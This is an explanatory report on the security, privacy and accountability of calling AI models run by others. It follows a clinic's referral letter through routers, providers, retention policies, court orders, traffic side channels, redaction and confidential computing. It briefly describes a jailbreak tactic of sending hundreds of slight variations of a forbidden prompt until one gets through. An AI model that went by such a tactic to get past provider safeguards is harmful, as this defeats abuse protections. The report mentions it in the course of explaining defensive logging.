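# Sending requests to AI systems run by others: security, reliability and accountability

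## How a request reaches an AI system that someone else runs

Much of the software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a model on another organisation's machines. It sends text to the model over the internet and uses the reply. It does this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another. The controller is the system that decides what to send and what to do with the reply. (The "data controller" of European privacy law is a different term.) The provider is the organisation that runs the model and answers requests, and the endpoint is the network address where requests for a named model go. Often another company runs a router between the controller and the provider. The router receives requests in readable form and forwards them to one or more providers.

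The customer sends data, sometimes very sensitive, to machines it cannot inspect, and the customer's software may act on the reply before a person has read it.

### Why systems delegate

In early 2023 ChatGPT could not process images or speech, but thousands of specialised models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, could. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early example, made ChatGPT the controller of these models. ChatGPT split a user's request into tasks, noted which tasks needed the output of others, and picked a model for each. The surrounding software ran those models, and ChatGPT wrote an answer from the results. To narrow the choice of models, the software filtered them by task type, ranked them by number of downloads and put the descriptions of the top few into ChatGPT's prompt. This selection step relied on download counts and descriptions written by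 other people, and did not test the models.

Today people usually send requests to AI systems run by others for reasons of capability and cost. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves and sell access. Running a model is expensive even when its weights are public. The smallest deployment unit of the open model Kimi K2 for long inputs takes 16 data-centre processors, according to the official guide cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Remote calls are therefore routine. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often a word or part of one.

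### One request, field by field

For example, a clinic receives a referral letter from a family doctor. The letter gives the patient's name, date of birth, medication and history of irregular heartbeat. The clinic's controller has to work out which department should see the patient and how soon, then book the appointment. It sends the letter through a router to a remote model, which replies with a request for the clinic's software to make the booking.

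The request is a structured document made of named fields, with a few lines called headers on top. Formats differ between providers, but Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its Claude models, describes a typical one. The model name is a string of text, such as `claude-opus-4-5` or the dated `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. The system prompt contains the instructions, which here are to read the referral, choose a department and find the earliest suitable date. The user data, in this case a scan of the letter, go into a list of messages, which can hold text, images and PDF files. This API is stateless, so each follow-up request has to include all the earlier messages.

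The tool definitions come next. A tool is an operation that the model can request, and each definition gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The clinic defines one tool, `book_appointment`, which takes a patient reference, a department, a date and a level of urgency. The clinic sends the model this definition but not the code behind it. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message and bills them as input. A clinic with fifty tools therefore sends a fair description of its internal systems with every letter. A separate field controls whether the model may call tools.

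The credential, usually an API key, is sent in a header. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the key as a static secret that the customer sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use the clinic's account until the clinic revokes it or it expires. Anthropic's *API overview* also documents short-lived access tokens, which limit how long a copied credential works. OpenAI accepts either kind of credential in the same header, and other headers can name the organisation and project to charge.

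The rest of the request consists of settings. One caps the length of the reply. Another, temperature, controls how random the wording is, though Anthropic warns that results are not fully deterministic even at zero. The same model can therefore answer two identical requests differently, which makes it harder to check from outside which model is answering. A customer can also specify the region where processing should happen and attach an identifier for the end user. Anthropic asks that this identifier contain no name, email address or phone number, but that does little to protect the clinic's patient, whose name is in the letter.

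### The reply

The reply to the clinic can contain text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured block with the tool's name and inputs, such as `book_appointment` with the inputs "cardiology", "14 December" and "urgent". Another field gives the reason the model stopped, for example that it finished, hit the length limit, refused or requested a tool run.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model requests an action and the customer's own code carries it out. The clinic's software reads the inputs, books the slot and sends the model a second request. This contains the original messages, the model's first reply and the outcome of the booking, so the original messages are sent at least twice for one appointment. The model then writes a confirmation or requests another tool.

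Anthropic runs some tools (web search, page fetching and code execution) on its own servers. It may run them several times within one request, and the customer normally learns what ran only when the response arrives. A remote agent does even more outside the customer's systems, taking its own actions to complete a delegated task.

The reply also repeats a model name and reports usage, the number of tokens in and out. Neither is easy to check. Whoever sends the reply fills in the name, and Anthropic notes that the token counts do not match the visible text one to one because the API reformats a request before the model processes it.

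*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the usage counts from 20 commercial routers with those from the official APIs. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Six services let the researchers see account balances, and at all six the deductions matched the reported usage at the listed price, to the cent. One of those six was among the five with higher counts, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. The router may have added text to the request, or it may have reported tokens that were never sent to the model. Customers can't tell which from their side of the connection, even when the charge matches the reported usage.

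### Who handles the letter

Developers put a router in the path for practical reasons. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists key management, routing across models, lower cost, fallback to another model when the first fails, and a single endpoint that hides the differences between providers. Wu and colleagues add convenient payment and access to models that are unavailable in the customer's region. The price of this convenience is a longer chain of custody. In the clinic's case the letter can pass through:

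1. the family doctor's practice, which writes it;
2. the clinic, whose controller builds the request and whose booking software carries out the tool call;
3. the router's operator, which checks the clinic's credential, chooses a provider account and forwards the request, perhaps to a second router;
4. the company that owns the router's servers, if the operator rents them;
5. the provider, which may or may not be the model's developer;
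6. outside services, if the request lets the provider's own tools contact them.

The fifth entry is not always obvious. According to Anthropic, Amazon operates the Claude service on its Bedrock platform, while Anthropic operates the one on Microsoft's Foundry. Two customers who both use Claude through a cloud company may therefore be sending their requests to different organisations. A request can also pass through several components within one organisation. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) mentions gateways, logging systems and software that inserts default settings or policy text before the request reaches the model.

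Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts the traffic between two machines and lets the one that opens the connection check the other's identity. Someone tapping the clinic's internet line sees only scrambled bytes. But TLS protects each connection separately. A router ends the clinic's TLS connection, decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the prompt, the reply and every tool input and output are therefore readable inside the router while it handles the request. This is part of such a router's normal operation.

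The clinic's TLS check confirms that it has reached the router, and the router's check confirms that it has reached the provider. Neither check lets the clinic itself confirm that it has reached the provider. The clinic presents a key issued by the router, which the router replaces with a provider key from its own pool of accounts. The provider therefore sees the router as its customer, and may have no record under the clinic's name if the clinic later asks what happened to a particular letter. Without the router, the clinic would connect directly to the provider, but the provider could still read the letter, because TLS ends there and an ordinary model server needs readable text.

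Two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures, can work across multiple hops. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm who signed the message and that the message has not changed since.

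Guan combines the two. The provider hashes the request and the reply and signs the pair, and the client recomputes both hashes from what it sent and received. If a router changed the appointment from 14 December to 14 March, the hashes would not match. The signature does not prove that the answer is right, that no hidden instructions were present or that a particular set of weights produced the text, and a dishonest signer can sign anything. Ordinary APIs offer even less. Anthropic's documented reply format, for example, includes a signature on blocks of the model's reasoning but not on the reply as a whole.

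### What the clinic needs, and who might fail it

Security engineers would sort the clinic's requirements under four headings. Confidentiality means that only the parties who need the letter can read it. Integrity means that the letter and the reply both arrive unaltered, and that the reply comes from the model the clinic chose. Availability means that an answer comes when patients are waiting, within providers' limits on requests and tokens per minute. Accountability means that after a wrong booking or a leak, someone can establish what happened and who is responsible.

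A service can meet one of these requirements and fail another without any visible sign. Wu and colleagues note that a router can store conversations while returning correct answers, and no test of the answers will reveal the storage.

The same symptom can also have different causes. Suppose the model starts sending heart patients to the wrong department. The provider may have made an honest mistake. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu et al.) describes vendors that run exactly the weights they advertise but whose serving software splits text into tokens differently or handles settings differently. Or the provider may be saving money, either by storing the weights at lower numerical precision without telling anyone or by model substitution, which means serving a different or degraded model under the advertised name. A malicious router operator could also be rewriting replies in transit. A provider may also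 act under compulsion, as when a court orders it to hand over stored letters or a government orders it to cut a customer off. The clinic then loses confidentiality or service even if the provider is honest and competent.

The distinction matters because most defences assume that somebody in the chain is trustworthy. For example, Xie and colleagues design a router whose operator cannot read the traffic, but they assume that the provider is honest. Similarly, a provider's signature exposes a cheating router but offers little protection if the provider cheats. Outside testing can show that an endpoint behaves differently from a copy the tester trusts, but it seldom identifies the kind of fault. The difference might come from a bug, a cost-saving measure or a fallback disclosed in the terms of service.

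### What changes when the model is not yours

A clinic that ran the model on its own machines would avoid all of these hops and have controls that an API customer lacks.

| Control | Clinic runs the model | Clinic calls an API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds the file and can compare its hash with the published one | Receives a model name |
| Version | Stays the same until the clinic changes it | Provider decides what runs behind the name and for how long |
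| Logs | Complete, including settings and errors inside the server | Its own copy of each exchange, a request ID and a usage count |
| Location | Chooses the building | Can request a region, where the provider offers the choice, and reads back the one reported |
| Off switch | Can stop the model, or keep it running | Can stop sending and revoke its key; cannot recall what it sent or keep the service alive |

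A small clinic that runs a model locally may secure its server less well than a large provider would, and most clinics cannot afford the 16 processors for Kimi K2. Clinics cannot run the most capable models locally, because the developers do not release the weights.

The API customer still controls what it sends and what it does with the response. The clinic's software selects which parts of the letter go into the request. It can also refuse to carry out the tool call, for example if the booking is for a patient who does not exist or a department the clinic does not have, regardless of which party along the route introduced the error.

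## What the remote side learns, and how to send it less

Once a machine at the far end decrypts the clinic's referral letter, the clinic loses control of it and depends on the provider's promises about storage, reading and deletion. That machine may not belong to the provider. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm, to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses, and the decryption takes place in the chosen region.

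### After the letter arrives

The provider's software splits the letter into tokens, and the model computes a set of intermediate numbers for each one, called the key-value cache. Providers often keep this cache for a while so that a later request that begins with the same text can skip that computation. Google's Gemini models cache by default. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the cache is held in memory, some models also store it on disk, and it lasts at most 24 hours. A customer can turn off the disk copies or the whole cache.

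Automated classifiers check for misuse, such as attempts to build weapons or break into computers. OpenAI records prompts, replies and the classifiers' results in abuse-monitoring logs. It separately stores "application state", which is data that a feature needs later, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. The clinic could therefore have two copies of the same letter at OpenAI, with different deletion dates.

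If a classifier flags the letter, a person may read it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read stored conversations with its most capable models by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of chats without consent, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

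Many customers worry most about providers training on their data, and the business terms on this are fairly clear. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic and Google Cloud also require permission. The terms for free access can be very different. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google could use content from the unpaid tier to improve its products, and human reviewers could read it. Google told customers not to submit personal information to that tier. The terms also barred use in clinical practice on any tier, so the clinic would have broken them even as a paying customer.

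### What "zero data retention" leaves out

The table below compares three companies' terms for business customers as of late 2026. The Anthropic column draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Google column also draws on Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Cloud, most Gemini models |
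|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; the newer Responses interface also stores replies for at least 30 days by default | Deletion within 30 days | Caches for up to 24 hours |
| Flagged content | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 | Up to 90 days, for customers on the standard online terms |
| Route to zero retention | OpenAI's approval | Agreement with the sales team | Customer changes several settings; a negotiated master agreement removes abuse logging by default |
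| Storage that remains | Uploaded files, batch jobs, saved conversations | Uploaded files, batch jobs (29 days), code-execution data (up to 30 days) | Queries for search results (3 days), prompts and outputs for map results (30 days) |

Anthropic states on its developer page that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models, but its privacy page gives the 30-day limit. A cautious clinic would plan for 30 days. The retention period also depends on the product. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for prompts and outputs sent through the Gemini developer API, which is a separate service from Google Cloud's.

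Under Anthropic's version of zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or replies on disk after it returns the response, but the model still processes the prompt and classifiers still scan it. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and must report by law.

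A developer can also send data outside a zero-retention arrangement without noticing. Suppose the clinic has such an arrangement with Anthropic and sends the night's letters as one batch to save money. The arrangement doesn't cover batch processing, and the clinic may not get an error message. Unless the developer changes a setting, it also doesn't cover newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool, because they run code on Anthropic's servers.

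Anthropic offers health organisations a different arrangement built around HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It permits storage but adds encryption, access controls and audit logs, and the API rejects most requests that use a feature it doesn't cover. However, if the developer asks Anthropic to strictly enforce the input format of the clinic's `book_appointment` tool, Anthropic caches the tool's schema separately, without the protections it gives to messages. A schema that lists the clinic's patients as permitted values would put their names in that cache.

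Location settings have similar gaps. A British clinic can have OpenAI store its content in the United Kingdom, but OpenAI doesn't offer processing there and may process the letter elsewhere. Usage data, billing records and output schemas may leave the region regardless of the setting.

The strongest models come with stricter logging. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Mythos and Fable models because, it argues, some attacks show up only across many requests, such as one that sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Clinics can still use these models under Anthropic's HIPAA agreement, but the 30-day retention applies. Google Cloud logs every prompt and reply for these models and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families, unless the model's developer approves an exemption. Anthropic writes that data retained this way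 stays in the cloud company's environment. Google writes that customers of Claude Fable 5 must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, so a clinic relying on Anthropic's description has reason to ask about Google's requirement.

Many regulated customers objected to the storage, and both developers responded with designs that let customers keep the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which content stays on the customer's infrastructure, automated systems look for patterns across it, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. Weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduced a similar design, in which activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, and alerts go to the customer's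 staff. Both designs depend on the provider's software handling the data as described. Both also leave the customer with another store of sensitive data to secure, and a small clinic, unlike a bank, probably has no team for that.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models, after written notice, when it needs to investigate severe risks. All these arrangements apply to an account, so a clinic that goes through a router gets the terms the router's operator negotiated, and its requests may also appear in any logs the operator keeps.

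### When stored data escapes the contract

A contract binds only the two companies that signed it, so a court, a bankruptcy trustee or an intruder can still obtain anything the provider has stored.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles in training. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands*. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. The order had in effect suspended the 30-day deletion limit for most customers without their agreement or OpenAI's.

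In October 2025 the parties agreed to a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed in the federal court in New York, which ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also went on saving logs for accounts linked to a list of named websites. If a clinic in Ohio had sent a referral letter in July 2025 without zero retention, OpenAI would have had to keep the model's reply after the order ended, but it would not have had to keep a reply to a clinic in Lyon.

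Courts can order a provider to disclose stored conversations as well as preserve them. The publishers also obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI proposed to search for the relevant chats and hand over only those, but Judge Wang rejected this, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Judge Wang considered sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting use of the logs. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in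 IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A provider in litigation can face complaints from users for keeping data and from opponents for deleting it. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

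When an AI provider goes bankrupt, the conversations it has stored can be sold. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said when announcing the result that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. These are consumer chats, often more intimate than a referral letter. A business customer of a failing provider or router should check whether its contract requires deletion before a transfer.

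Intruders can obtain a provider's data without legal process. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, model weights or source code. It said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet covered the dispute in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). On Anthropic's account, the intrusion would not have exposed the clinic's letters, but it might have exposed the clinic's contact details, which a fraudster could use to write a convincing email about its API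 key.

### What an eavesdropper sees in encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch the clinic's internet connection, such as its internet company or a person on the same wireless network, can learn something about a reply without breaking any encryption. AI providers often stream replies, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each piece but barely changes its length, so the observer sees the packet sizes and the time between packets, a pattern that varies with the content.

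In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested how much this pattern reveals. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent them all to 28 models, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic from sizes and timing alone. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means every conversation on the target topic ranks above every unrelated one.

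When the target is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms, so high scores can mislead. To account for this, the researchers projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For many models, a classifier with a strict threshold would raise no false alarms and still catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations. The attacker has to choose the topic in advance and train on the right model, and learns the subject but not the words. The subject alone may be enough to expose a patient whose clinic asks about HIV or a termination.

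The researchers tried padding packets with random text, sending several tokens at once, and injecting dummy packets. Each defence weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service added a field of random length to streamed replies, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft considered the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure. The clinic has the simpler option of turning streaming off, since its software gains little from streaming when it can't book anything until the tool call is complete. An observer then sees one reply with a total size and a delay.

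The key-value cache can also leak information. If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, anyone can send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast start suggests that somebody recently sent text with the same opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by sending a random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same opening from another, and comparing the second prompt's delay before the first token with the delay for fresh prompts. Using random text ruled out accidental matches with other people's requests. The researchers found caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which, including OpenAI, shared the cache across customers. After the researchers disclosed the results, at least five providers changed their systems or documentation.

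The leak is real but hard to exploit against the clinic, because the cached text has to match from its first token. An attacker would need the clinic's exact system prompt before guessing anything about a patient. A provider can close the leak by giving each customer a separate cache, and Google Cloud now describes its caches as limited to a single customer project.

### Taking the patient out of the letter

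Removing information from the letter reduces all these exposures. The clinic can do this by redaction, which works with any provider. It finds the identifying details, replaces them with placeholders, keeps a table of the replacements on its own machine and restores the originals when the reply arrives. Protected hardware, designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data, is an alternative, but most APIs do not use it.

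A text filter would not work with the clinic's current setup, because the clinic sends a scan and the filter cannot remove a name from an image. The clinic first has to convert the scan to text on its own computer, without sending the image or its file name. It can then run a model there to detect personal data in the text. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes one such model, which OpenAI released with public weights in April 2026. It detects names, addresses, phone numbers, account details and secrets such as API keys, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data*.

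The invented letter says that Ingrid Halvorsen, born 9 February 1951, of 3 Quay Street, has had an irregular heartbeat since 2019 and takes apixaban and bisoprolol. On 21 November she fainted while conducting the town choir. Her son, the village pharmacist, measured her pulse at 140. Dr Okafor of Quay Street Surgery signed the letter.

| Detail in the letter | After a typical filter | What a reader could still work out |
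|---|---|---|
| Name and address | `PATIENT_1`, `ADDRESS_1` | Nothing from the placeholder itself |
| Date of birth | `DATE_1` | Nothing, but the model loses her age |
| Doctor and surgery | `DOCTOR_1`, `PLACE_1` | Little, unless the filter misses the letterhead |
| Heart condition and two drugs | Unchanged | A match with leaked pharmacy or insurance records |
| Fainted conducting the town choir | Unchanged, apart from the date | Her identity, to anyone who was there |
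| Son is the village pharmacist | Unchanged | One family |

The filter has removed everything that looks like an identifier, but it has left two phrases that would identify Mrs Halvorsen to many people in the town. It has also removed her age, which the model needs. Doctors commonly estimate stroke risk in patients with this kind of heart condition using a score that gives extra weight to those aged 75 or over. Mrs Halvorsen is 75, so the clinic should send "aged 75 or over". A band such as 70 to 79 would not show whether she had reached 75.

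To reveal less, the clinic might ask which department should see a patient aged 75 or over with a known irregular heartbeat, on apixaban and bisoprolol, who fainted two weeks ago with a pulse of 140. This leaves out the choir, the son and the surgery, which don't affect the medical question. The two weeks have to stay because they affect the urgency, but a provider that knows when the request arrived can use them to work out roughly when the patient fainted. A provider dealing directly with the clinic can also identify it from the API key. Anyone reading the request to find out who the patient is would then only have to search among that clinic's patients, a far smaller group than the whole country.

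A few ordinary details can identify a person even when the name is removed. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that postal code, sex and full date of birth single out 87% of people in the United States. Golle (2006) repeated the exercise with newer census data and got 63%. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to free text. It matched sanitised records to individuals using a few harmless-looking facts, then measured how much else an attacker could learn. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions built around patient descriptions, Microsoft's commercial redaction tool failed to protect 74% of the information. Adding random noise to the text protected it better but made it much less useful.

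Restoring the originals can also go wrong. The letter mentions two people, and if the model mixes up their placeholders, the clinic's software could book the son instead of the patient. The clinic should also use new placeholders for each letter, because if a patient is always `PATIENT_4711`, the provider accumulates a history of that patient. Filters can also remove too much. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a cause of rapid heartbeat, is named after three doctors, and a filter that masks their names deletes the diagnosis.

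*Preempt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) handles values according to how the model uses them. If only the format matters, as with an account number, the software encrypts the value into another of the same format and decrypts it on return. If the size matters, as with an age or a salary, the software adds a controlled amount of random noise. This mathematically limits what the provider can infer from the altered values, but it does not protect unaltered details such as the choir. The noise can also cause errors near thresholds, for example by changing 75 to 73.

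### Letting a local model do the asking

A small model on the clinic's own machine can rewrite the whole question to remove clues that a list of identifiers would miss. *PAPILLON* (Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. The local model rewrites the user's request without the private details. The remote model answers the new prompt, and the local model combines that answer with the original request to write the final reply. In tests on real chatbot conversations that contained personal information, the best version kept response quality high for 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the personal details.

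The two figures give a clinic reason for both encouragement and caution. About one request in seven got a worse answer, and some personal details remained after the rewriting. The leak figure also covers only details that the researchers had labelled as personal, so a passing mention of the choir might not be counted. Local models have improved since 2024, and a newer one may well do better, but the clinic would have to measure that on its own letters.

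In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) went further and kept the document on the local machine, so the remote model never sees the full text. In the simplest version, the remote model chats with a local model that can read the document. On long financial, medical and scientific documents, this reached 87% of the remote model's performance when working alone, at about a thirtieth of the remote cost. In a second version, the remote model breaks the job into small tasks for the local one. This reached 97.9% of the remote model's solo performance, at a remote cost 5.7 times lower than using the remote model alone. The researchers wanted to save money and did not measure privacy. The local model's messages can still quote the document, so the clinic would need to filter them too.

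For many letters, the clinic may not need a remote model. A small local model can sort a clear referral into one of a dozen departments, and ordinary booking software can find the date. The clinic could send out only the letters the local model is unsure about, after rewriting them. The remote side would then learn nothing about the routine patients, but the weaker model would decide which cases are hard. If it confidently classifies Mrs Halvorsen's fainting as routine, her letter never reaches the stronger model, which might have classified it differently. Before relying on this arrangement, the clinic should test it on past referrals with known outcomes and count the urgent ones that the local model fails to send on.

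## Hardware that hides the request from its operator

Even a careful rewrite of Mrs Halvorsen's letter leaves the provider with readable medical details. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the server can read the text inside a region of the processor whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or change, even with full control of the operating system.

Early versions, called enclaves, protected a single program. Current server chips can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. They encrypt its memory with keys that the operator never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has a matching mode for its GPUs, the processors that run most large models. The industry calls the whole approach confidential computing.

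### From loading the code to releasing the letter

Isolation alone tells the clinic nothing about which program is running inside. For that it needs remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of which code is loaded. Xie and colleagues describe the general scheme, which for the clinic would run as follows:

1. The operator loads a software image, including the program that runs the model, into the protected region.
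2. The platform computes a hash of the image, called the measurement.
3. The program inside creates an encryption key pair. It passes the public key to the hardware, along with a random number that the clinic has just chosen.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number. The signing key traces back to the chip maker.
5. The clinic's software checks the signature, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
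6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the letter so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and sends it.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report, and the public key ties the report to this connection. A GPU in confidential mode issues its own signed report, which the clinic also has to check. The clinic should finish these checks before it sends any data. Xie and colleagues criticise existing attested routers that let the client check only afterwards.

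A valid report proves, in their words, "code identity, not benignity". A program that copies every letter to a disk can also produce a valid report. The clinic therefore needs to know what the measured program does, which requires published source code and a reproducible build. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source gets the same image, byte for byte, and so the same measurement. Without one, an auditor could approve harmless source code while the operator ran an image compiled from something else. A small clinic won't audit the code itself, so it depends on outsiders who do, and on a public log of approved versions that makes it hard for the operator to secretly give one customer a different build.

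Audited code can still have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in the code of Apple's private AI cloud, which earned its finder $150,000. In a path traversal, a crafted file name makes a program reach files outside the folder it should use. Attestation would not have detected this flaw, because it confirms which code a server is running but does not check that code for bugs.

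The step that ties the report to the connection also has a weakness. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which adds attestation to the ordinary encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying the report. The client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The report identifies the software that is running but doesn't establish where the machine is. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems.

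Protected hardware also leaves the size and timing of messages visible, so an observer can still use the packet patterns that Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* exploited.

### Apple's private cloud, now partly in Google's data centres

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the system's five requirements. "Stateless computation" means a server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. "Enforceable guarantees" means technical controls back the promises, not just company policy. "No privileged runtime access" rules out a back door for staff, even during an outage. "Non-targetability" means an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" lets outside researchers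 inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it.

An Apple device sends data only to servers whose software measurement appears in a public log. Requests also pass through privacy relays with anonymous credentials, which makes them harder to link to a person, as Carroll notes in a summary of the design.

In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would run in other companies' data centres for the first time, starting with Google Cloud. The new servers use Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, according to CIO Dive. Apple is still running its own servers as well. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the Google Cloud part as a preview expanding over the summer.

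Google also helped to build the models. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. NVIDIA describes the models as Apple Foundation Models, which Apple and Google custom-built with the technologies behind Gemini. Under either description, a Siri request on Google Cloud goes to a server in a Google building that runs under Apple's privacy rules, not to the ordinary Gemini service under Google's usual terms.

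As a result, iPhone owners have to trust more companies. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and guards the building for its own servers. On Google Cloud, owners still rely on Apple's software, but also on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google and on Google's control over who can touch the machines. Carroll reports that Apple keeps cryptographically verifiable inventories of the hardware and relies on several vendors' roots of trust, the built-in keys on which signatures depend. A forged report from one vendor's chip should therefore not be enough for a rogue server to be accepted. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

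### Google's version, and what a business can rent

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on phones and other personal devices, and the device checks the server's attestation before sending data. Google writes the software, supplies much of the hardware and runs the buildings. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the system for Google, concluded that the design greatly limits the exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The design therefore mainly protects against rogue employees and intruders.

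In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a persistent memory layer that works across a user's devices. Xie and colleagues point out that an enclave with stored data has to defend against an operator who restores an older version of that data. A stateless service avoids this problem, but when memory is stored, an operator might bring back something the user had deleted.

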